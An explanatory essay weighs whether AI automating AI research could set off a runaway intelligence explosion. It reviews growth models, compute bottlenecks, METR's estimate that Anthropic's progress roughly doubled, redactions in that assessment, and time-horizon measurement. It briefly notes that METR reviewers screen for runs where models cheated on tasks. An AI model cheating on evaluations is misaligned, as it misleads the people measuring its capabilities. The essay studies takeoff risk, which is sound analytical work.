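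Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. On an index such as Epoch's, each doubling of efficiency adds roughly the same number of points, so exponential growth in efficiency looks like a straight line. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. This sounds like a very low r, but a prediction of linear progress on such an index may be equivalent to a prediction of exponential growth in efficiency.

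Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time an AI works before making a mistake becomes infinite once its success rate reaches 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes with a stated reliability, behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems.

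### How long each round takes

The growth equation assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately. But AI improves in rounds: people or AI systems design a new model, train it and then use it to develop the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Taking it into account changes the conditions for a runaway.

Suppose each round takes a year and squares A. Starting from 2, A goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes four billion in the fifth year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite on every date. Rounds of fixed length never produce a true runaway, however large the gains, because only finitely many rounds have taken place by any date and each has added a finite amount.

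If the rounds get shorter, taking 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 24 months. A then passes every finite level within those two years, even if each round adds only one unit. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described a version of this in 1985. If AI did the work behind Moore's law and its first doubling of computer speed took two years, the next would take one year and the third six months, because the AI researchers would run on the faster computers. Computer speed would reach infinity after four years.

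For a runaway, the rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If the nth round takes 12/n months, the rounds last 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on. They become arbitrarily short, but their total length grows without limit. The hundredth round takes less than four days, and by then more than five years have passed. This sequence never produces a runaway, whatever happens in each round.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but repeatedly improving that software without changing the model would soon stop helping. Designing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore expects growth to speed up while AI takes over more of the research and generation times shrink. Once they can shrink no further,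 growth would settle into a fast exponential and eventually level off.

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential for a while without reaching infinity. Suppose an AI measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. In the growth equation, rising percentages mean that r is above 1 and that the measure will reach infinity in a finite time. Ord points out that this pattern could go on for ever without reaching infinity. It would still multiply the measure by about 310 within a year.

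As the last figure shows, the result offers little comfort to people who worry about a fast takeoff. If the rounds shrank to three months and each doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow 16-fold a year for as long as this lasted. Ord stresses that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the curve kept its shape, for example if AI made research ten times as fast.

### Several feedback loops at once

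Software is only one of the things AI could help to improve. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend Jones's model to several kinds of research that help each other, and to the economy that pays for them. The central quantity is the percentage by which the pace of discovery in one sector rises when the technology in another improves by 1%. Here is an example with two sectors and invented numbers:

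| | If software improves by 1% | If chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of discovery in software rises by | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Pace of discovery in chips rises by | 0.4% | 0.6% |

If chips stay the same, software research can't sustain an acceleration, because 0.7 is below 1. Chip research can't either if software stays the same. Now suppose software improves by 1% and chips by 0.8%. The pace of discovery then rises by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1% in software and by 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88% in chips. Each of these is 1.1 times the improvement in that sector, so both sectors accelerate together. The number 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue, and growth accelerates by itself if this eigenvalue exceeds 1. With only one sector, the dominant eigenvalue is r.

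An estimate for software alone can therefore understate the overall feedback. Cunningham and colleagues extend this model with financial feedback loops, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data. In principle, these loops could produce an acceleration even without better algorithms. AI companies already reinvest revenue in this way on a small scale, although investors still fund most of their spending.

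These wider loops are also slower. A company can install better software on existing chips within days, but has to wait for new chips and for the buildings and power stations they need. Local opposition can also hold up construction, and according to Cunningham and colleagues it led to at least 20 data centre projects being cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026. For a takeoff lasting a year or less, most of the feedback would have to come from software.

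### The compute bottleneck

Researchers usually have to test their ideas for better training methods, and tests use compute. If the number of AI systems doing this research grows while the stock of chips stays the same, they may have to wait to run experiments. Sceptics consider this one of the strongest reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion driven by software.

Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. If σ is 0, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. The following table shows how much research effort rises if compute stays fixed and both inputs start out equally important.

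| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 100 times as many | No limit on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. In the first row, infinitely many researchers would only double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition for a runaway depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, λ times researchers' share of research effort has to exceed β. With λ = 0.5, β = 0.3 and a share of one third, r falls from 1.2 to about 0.87, so there is no runaway. If σ is below 1, a runaway requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill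 and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If a company can easily use compute in place of people, it should respond by buying a lot more compute for each employee. If it can't, the ratio should hardly move. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and analysed them in two ways:

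- **Raw compute.** The inputs are researchers and the total compute available for research. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so people can easily stand in for compute.
- **Frontier experiments.** The inputs are researchers and the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest model. The estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

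The results differ because models grew so fast. A unit of compute got cheaper, but an experiment at the scale of the newest model got more expensive, and its cost rose faster than wages. Which estimate is better depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu show that a constant saving of this kind doesn't affect their conditions, but an AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests could ease the bottleneck.

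There is some evidence against the raw-compute version. If it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely. The frontier version, however, has a serious weakness in its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, when the aim is to see how companies vary it. They acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The one-third figure is also doubtful. It came from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Epoch later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

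Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. This seems right, because two estimates from the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is possible.

A shortage of training compute could also slow progress. Some algorithmic advances help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capabilities equal training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips. The real relationship is surely less strict, but past progress may still overstate what better algorithms can achieve on a fixed stock of chips, because it took place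 while training compute grew four- to fivefold a year.

### How strong is the loop now?

Instead of assuming that AI already does all the research, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much the AI of 2026 contributes. Their calculation multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{loop strength} = \text{return to research} \times \text{extra effort per index point} \times \text{index points from efficiency}$$

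An acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1.

The return to research is λ/β, and past growth rates provide a rough estimate of it. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, so efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year. Efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate, so the return is about 1.

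They use Epoch's index to estimate how efficiency affects capabilities, assuming that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of extra training compute. Past models gained about 6.5 points on the index each time compute rose 2.7-fold (one natural-log unit), so doubling efficiency should add about 4.5 points.

No good data exist on how much each extra index point adds to research effort, so the authors calculate how large the effect would have to be. With a return of 1, research effort has to double for efficiency to keep doubling at the same pace. If nothing else increases research effort, the 4.5 points from the last doubling of efficiency have to double it, which works out at roughly 15% more effort per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more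 productive.

They then compare this with a rough estimate of what happened. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. The loop strength is then a little under 0.6, which is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

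The return to research could change this verdict. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly growth in efficiency that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending partly on whether they cover only the first stage of training or the whole process. If research effort has tripled each year, the threshold moves as follows:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Effort needed per index point |
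|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, the reported 9% would already meet the threshold. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return and raises the threshold.

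Feedback can speed up progress even when the loop strength is below 1. If outside growth in people and chips continues at a steady rate, a loop of strength s eventually makes efficiency grow at least 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would without feedback. This is at least twice as fast for a strength of 0.5 and at least ten times as fast for 0.9. An acceleration such as the one METR measured at Anthropic therefore does not prove that AI could keep accelerating without more people and chips.

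### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he says the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong as it is just to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He credits the model to Cunningham and colleagues, but their own rough figures seem at first to conflict with his estimate. They put the loop's strength at a little under 0.6, which is less than a factor of two short of sustaining itself.

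Two adjustments to their inputs close most of the gap. The fourfold productivity gain is employees' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, and research effort includes compute for experiments too. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff count for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total effort by a factor of only about 1.6 (the cube root of 4). That is 2.9% per index point, and the loop falls short by a factor of about 5.

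If the true productivity gain is twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the loop falls short by a factor of about 11. Naam's range is therefore reasonable for that period, but the calculation depends on two rather shaky numbers, the one-third share and the self-reported gains. At the low end of METR's range, a 1.4-fold gain, the loop would fall short by a factor of more than 20.

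The calculation also averages over 16 index points, during which AI went from hardly helping research to helping it a lot. If the whole gain came with the last eight points, the loop at the end of the period was twice as strong as the average. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Naam allows for breakthroughs and admits that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He also expects AI to keep improving very fast compared with nearly any other technology.

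In his blog essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on whether an intelligence explosion is near.

### What happens once AI does all the research

Most people who think an explosion is plausible have a later stage in mind. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI has fully automated AI research and that the stock of chips is fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the AI workforce. They argue that doubling the workforce could well more than double efficiency again, in which case the feedback would outweigh diminishing returns.

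They also consider the objection that each new model needs months of training. If AI makes training more efficient, the next model takes less time to train. They don't suggest that this could go on for ever, and Ord expects training time to reach a lower limit. But his own examples show that such a limit would rule out infinite growth more clearly than it would rule out a year of very fast growth.

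*The AI explosion might never happen*, a more sceptical response to Davidson's 2023 report, notes that the report had already allowed for feedback from software either dying out or continuing to grow. Davidson's median estimate for a takeoff was 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years, counted from AI that could readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks. Most of that range lies outside a fast takeoff as defined here, even though it includes some cases where the feedback loop is strong.

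The history of software doesn't clearly show whether λ exceeds β. Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence as imperfect and mixed across fields. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at 1, which is exactly on the borderline. If AI did all the research and compute never ran short, the loop strength would equal this return, because research effort would rise in step with efficiency.

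The table below combines their figures with the different views of compute to show where the disagreement comes from. Each number is a loop strength, and acceleration sustains itself when that strength is above 1. The rows about full automation count only growth in the number of artificial researchers, not improvements in their quality.

| How research effort responds to better AI | Efficiency has grown 3-fold a year | Efficiency has grown 10-fold a year |
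|---|---|---|
| 2026, staff twice as productive, staff a third of effort | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2026, staff four times as productive, staff a third of effort | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2026, all research effort four times as productive | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Full automation, more experiments essential | 0 | 0 |
| Full automation, researchers always a third of effort | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Full automation, researchers can replace compute | 1.0 | 2.1 |

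The choice between the two columns changes each result by a factor of about two. How strongly research effort responds to better AI matters much more, and it explains most of the gap between Naam's estimate and Eth and Davidson's. This response depends on how much of the research AI can do and how far extra researchers can make up for limited compute. Naam's figure is for a time when people still did much of the work, while Eth and Davidson's is for a time when AI does all of it. Both could be right, and the loop could become five or ten times as strong as AI takes over the last human tasks. But if experiments are essential, even full automation will not start an explosion.

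A strong loop might also last only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Progress could then come in spurts, with AI rapidly exhausting one kind of improvement while others continued at human speed. Most algorithmic progress may also really be progress in training data, and some of that progress may be hard to repeat.

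In a note on the paper, METR's Cunningham and Whitfill write that there is no overwhelming evidence for any of these obstacles, and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". This is compatible with their estimate that the loop was still too weak in 2026. They say the most uncertain part of the model is how AI's capabilities affect the pace of algorithmic progress.

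Better measurements would help, but Ord warns that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a runaway without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because a weak stretch now can be followed by a strong one later. He therefore suggests also requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. As a cheaper substitute, they propose asking research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

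## What has been observed inside AI companies

Growth models don't establish how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and the best place to find out is inside the companies that build it. Anthropic has published figures on how much of the company's work its model Claude does. In the autumn of 2026, it also let METR examine its internal data to see whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

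### Handing over tasks

By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software, according to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also reported a roughly eightfold rise in the amount of code it produced. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites the 80% figure and notes that, by Anthropic's account, AI was still poor at choosing which problems to work on.

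In September 2026 Arvind Narayanan argued that figures like these should not be taken as evidence of a takeoff. He said that handing tasks over to AI is different from automating a process, and that neither amounts to an intelligence explosion.

If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI does all of it instantly, they can finish only twice as many projects, because the rest of their work still takes as long as before. A fully automated research process would run without them, but even that would not start an intelligence explosion if there were too few chips for experiments.

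Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the same arithmetic to reach a less sceptical conclusion. Even if coding took no time, the amount of code could at most double, but it rose about eightfold, so something else must have changed too. Kwa thinks Anthropic's researchers plausibly became more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. Some of the new code may be longer than necessary, or be for minor jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. We have to look at the models themselves to find out whether Anthropic is building better ones faster.

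### METR's measurement

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and how employees used AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

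The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff did not ask to try these models, but they learned when each one became available to most Anthropic employees. They could therefore put the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The table compares how fast that number rose before and after October 2025, then gives METR's overall judgement.

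| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

In the main analysis, Anthropic's models made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before. The 95% interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or how METR constructed the scale.

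The index has no natural unit, so the measured acceleration depends on how its points are scaled. Suppose the best model went from 120 to 135 points in one year and from 135 to 165 in the next, doubling the pace. If the tasks that separate the newest models are less hard than the scale implies, the second gain might be only 20 points, and the pace would have risen by a third. METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and these produced the range from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

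METR offers two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores are probably the better guide.

Most of the METR team settled on a doubling, based on the index and other evidence, some of which they could not publish.

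### One jump or a lasting change

A single unusually good model can make a steady trend look like an acceleration. Mythos, a class of model that Anthropic introduced above its earlier Opus models, may be such a model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That view is harder to maintain when unreleased models are included, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

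A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used a Claude model to redraw METR's graph in several ways. In one version, which allows for a jump at Mythos, progress afterwards was about 1.6 times as fast as before. In another, which assumes that Mythos took ten weeks to affect research, it was about 1.7 times as fast. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast, but the margins of error are wide enough that the pattern could be noise.

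A more damaging objection accepts the faster pace but disputes its cause. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a very similar acceleration in mid-to-late 2024. Their scores began to rise about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that acceleration to AI research assistants, because they were not good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the two companies may have had the same one-off improvement at different times.

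Epoch AI also found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. This explanation would also account for the figure of 1.4, because if OpenAI's speed-up had already raised the trend for the whole industry, Anthropic's later speed-up would look smaller relative to that trend.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then. If the cause is a new training method that arrived late, progress should continue at its new speed, whereas if the cause is AI's help, progress should tend to speed up further as the models improve.

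### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which is much less than 80% of all progress. If the pace at which Anthropic improves its models has risen from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI's help would still be 1.2. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, AI adds about 0.3.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for its guess and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR was confident that the compute used in training had not started to grow faster, which removes the most obvious rival explanation but leaves several others. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with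 AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay noticed that a researcher's favoured interpretation appears in the published text only as a redacted non-AI factor.

Employees themselves reported much larger effects. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, where they voted with emoji, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure sounds incompatible with a doubling of progress, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both could be true. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

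1. **From capabilities to algorithms.** Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply 1.5 units where they used to supply 0.5, so they must improve three times as fast. With other reasonable assumptions the figure is about 2.5.
2. **From algorithms to labour.** Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes nine times as much work (3²). Cotra allows for a range of four to nine.
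3. **From starting to continuing.** Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary gain may be about tenfold.

The result is close to the 12 in the polls, so the two figures are compatible. But their agreement gives little independent support to either, because each step depends on an assumption and the calculation starts by supposing that AI caused the doubling. If extra researchers are nearly useless without extra experiments, the gain in step 2 would have to be far larger.

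### What the redactions leave out

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what it removed.

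Outsiders can therefore examine the trend in benchmark scores but not the two findings that matter most for a takeoff. METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause are mostly missing. Its analysis of bottlenecks is mostly missing too, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. One of the main disputes in the growth models is whether compute for experiments will run short. METR's answer may be right, but outsiders can't test it.

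Publishing the redacted evidence might not end the argument. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

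METR's independence matters more than usual because readers have to rely on its judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, Mowshowitz says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

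### Why well-specified tasks may mislead

METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is concerned that progress on "messy" tasks may not have accelerated in the same way. Deciding which of ten unpromising results deserves another month of work is a messy task, whereas speeding up a piece of code is well specified because anyone can time it.

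There are two reasons to expect a difference. First, developers can train models directly on tasks that a computer can grade. Chen and colleagues find that systems which train on their own output do well at code and mathematics, where answers can be checked, and get worse at tasks where they can't. Second, companies train for the benchmarks. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay, describes how laboratories pay for training data that looks almost identical to well-known tests. A company that spent more on such data could raise its score faster without improving as much at research.

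METR says overfitting to benchmarks may be a source of error, and that Anthropic's models come close to the maximum score on more and more of its tests. It also found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. METR's assessment therefore supports the claim that AI helps people do research faster, but gives only early hints of the process that Narayanan distinguishes from a collection of tasks.

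### Anthropic's risk report and its threshold

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR also had doubts about the earlier ones. METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic had not shown this. Anthropic's staff survey was small, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

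By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary written for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident in that rating. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

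METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but that these models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration. The report's "less than 2" was less informative than "about 2" would have been, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

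The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, meeting it requires that the company observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the speedup plausibly come from AI automating research, not from compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

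In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current models. The policy allows this, since an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. But the statement is partly a forecast, so it does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

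### Lambert's frictions

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he writes that an explosion requires a closed loop in which each model yields a bigger improvement than the last and nothing is lost along the way. He names three frictions that would prevent this:

- **Narrow automation.** AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error in predicting text. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and a lower error does not always give users a more useful model. Lambert saw a similar wave of enthusiasm during his doctorate, for software that searched automatically for better model designs, and it never changed his job.
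- **Too many agents.** A researcher who directs three or four agents gains a lot. Some can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents also duplicate each other's work.
- **Resources and politics.** People decide who gets compute, and Lambert doubts that they will let AI systems spend billions of dollars' worth of it on experiments without supervision. He considers this a fairly minor friction but a permanent one.

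Lambert expects AI to automate engineering and then routine model research, but he doubts that it will produce the next new approach to AI comparable to reasoning models.

The limit on how many agents one person can direct is the easiest to get around, because agents can direct other agents, and Anthropic says they already do. Lambert replies that the models will soon hit the same limit. His point about narrow automation is harder to answer with METR's data, because the index consists of the kind of task he expects AI to master.

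METR's result counts against Lambert's earlier forecast. In the 2025 essay he predicted a great deal of progress but no "obvious acceleration", and a doubling of the pace of progress would be fairly obvious. But Cotra's calculation also suggests that making researchers ten times as fast would only double that pace, with most of the gain lost to experiments and harder problems.

### What a doubling shows about a runaway

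Naam argued earlier in 2026 that no acceleration was visible. This view was defensible based on public models alone, but METR's data on unreleased models makes it difficult to hold about Anthropic's benchmark scores. He also estimated that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, and a doubling does not refute that separate claim.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the loop could be. If compute and algorithms each supplied half of the old pace of 1, algorithms now supply 1.5. AI accounts for 0.8 of that, so algorithms would supply 0.7 without it. On these figures, AI has roughly doubled the rate of algorithmic progress. In the growth models, a loop strength of 0.5 is enough to produce a lasting doubling, and self-sustaining acceleration requires more than 1. The loop could therefore be several times as strong as Naam thought and still be well below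 the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. It could also be stronger than 0.5 if the pace is still rising.

The doubling also might not last, because progress slows again as the easy ideas run out unless AI's help keeps growing. Cotra expects AI to improve fast enough to more than compensate. The following table shows how much outcomes could differ after one year at double pace.

| What happens to the pace next | Progress in the first year | Time to make ten years of progress at the old pace |
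|---|---|---|
| It falls back to the old level | 2 years' worth | 9 years |
| It stays at double | 2 years' worth | 5 years |
| It doubles again every year | 2 years' worth | 2.5 years |
| It doubles again with each further 2 years' worth of progress | 2 years' worth | Just under 2 years |

Only the bottom row is a runaway, in which progress would become infinite after two years if nothing intervened. Cotra says that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. But all four rows are identical in the first year, and METR's data cover only about the first year after the change.

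METR's main analysis finds two straight lines with one bend between them. Since a straight line on the index already means exponential growth in efficiency, a runaway would require the line to keep bending upwards. dprkay thinks a second bend may already be visible in 2026, although the data are too noisy to be sure. OpenAI's models offer a longer record, and nostalgebraist reads their scores as bending upwards once in 2024 and following a roughly straight line since.

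## Controlled tests of models on realistic work

METR's doubling concerns scores on well-specified tasks, and research involves much more than those. To find out how well such scores predict performance on real work, researchers have given the same realistic jobs to models, people, or people working with models under controlled conditions.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates a model by how long its tasks would take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

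1. **Collect tasks.** Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions, and a program can check the result.
2. **Time people on them.** METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then averages the times of those who succeed.
3. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
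4. **Fit a curve.** Success gets less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b\,(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b says how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. Take a model with a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6:

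| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

This model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. If the same curve holds for much shorter tasks, its 99% horizon is 3 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

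The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. At its horizon, a model has an even chance of success on average, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

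The people in step 2 are also new to each project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would often need less time. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### How fast the horizon is growing

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks instead of 170, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents new evidence on skills that matter for AI research, and the enlarged set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones.

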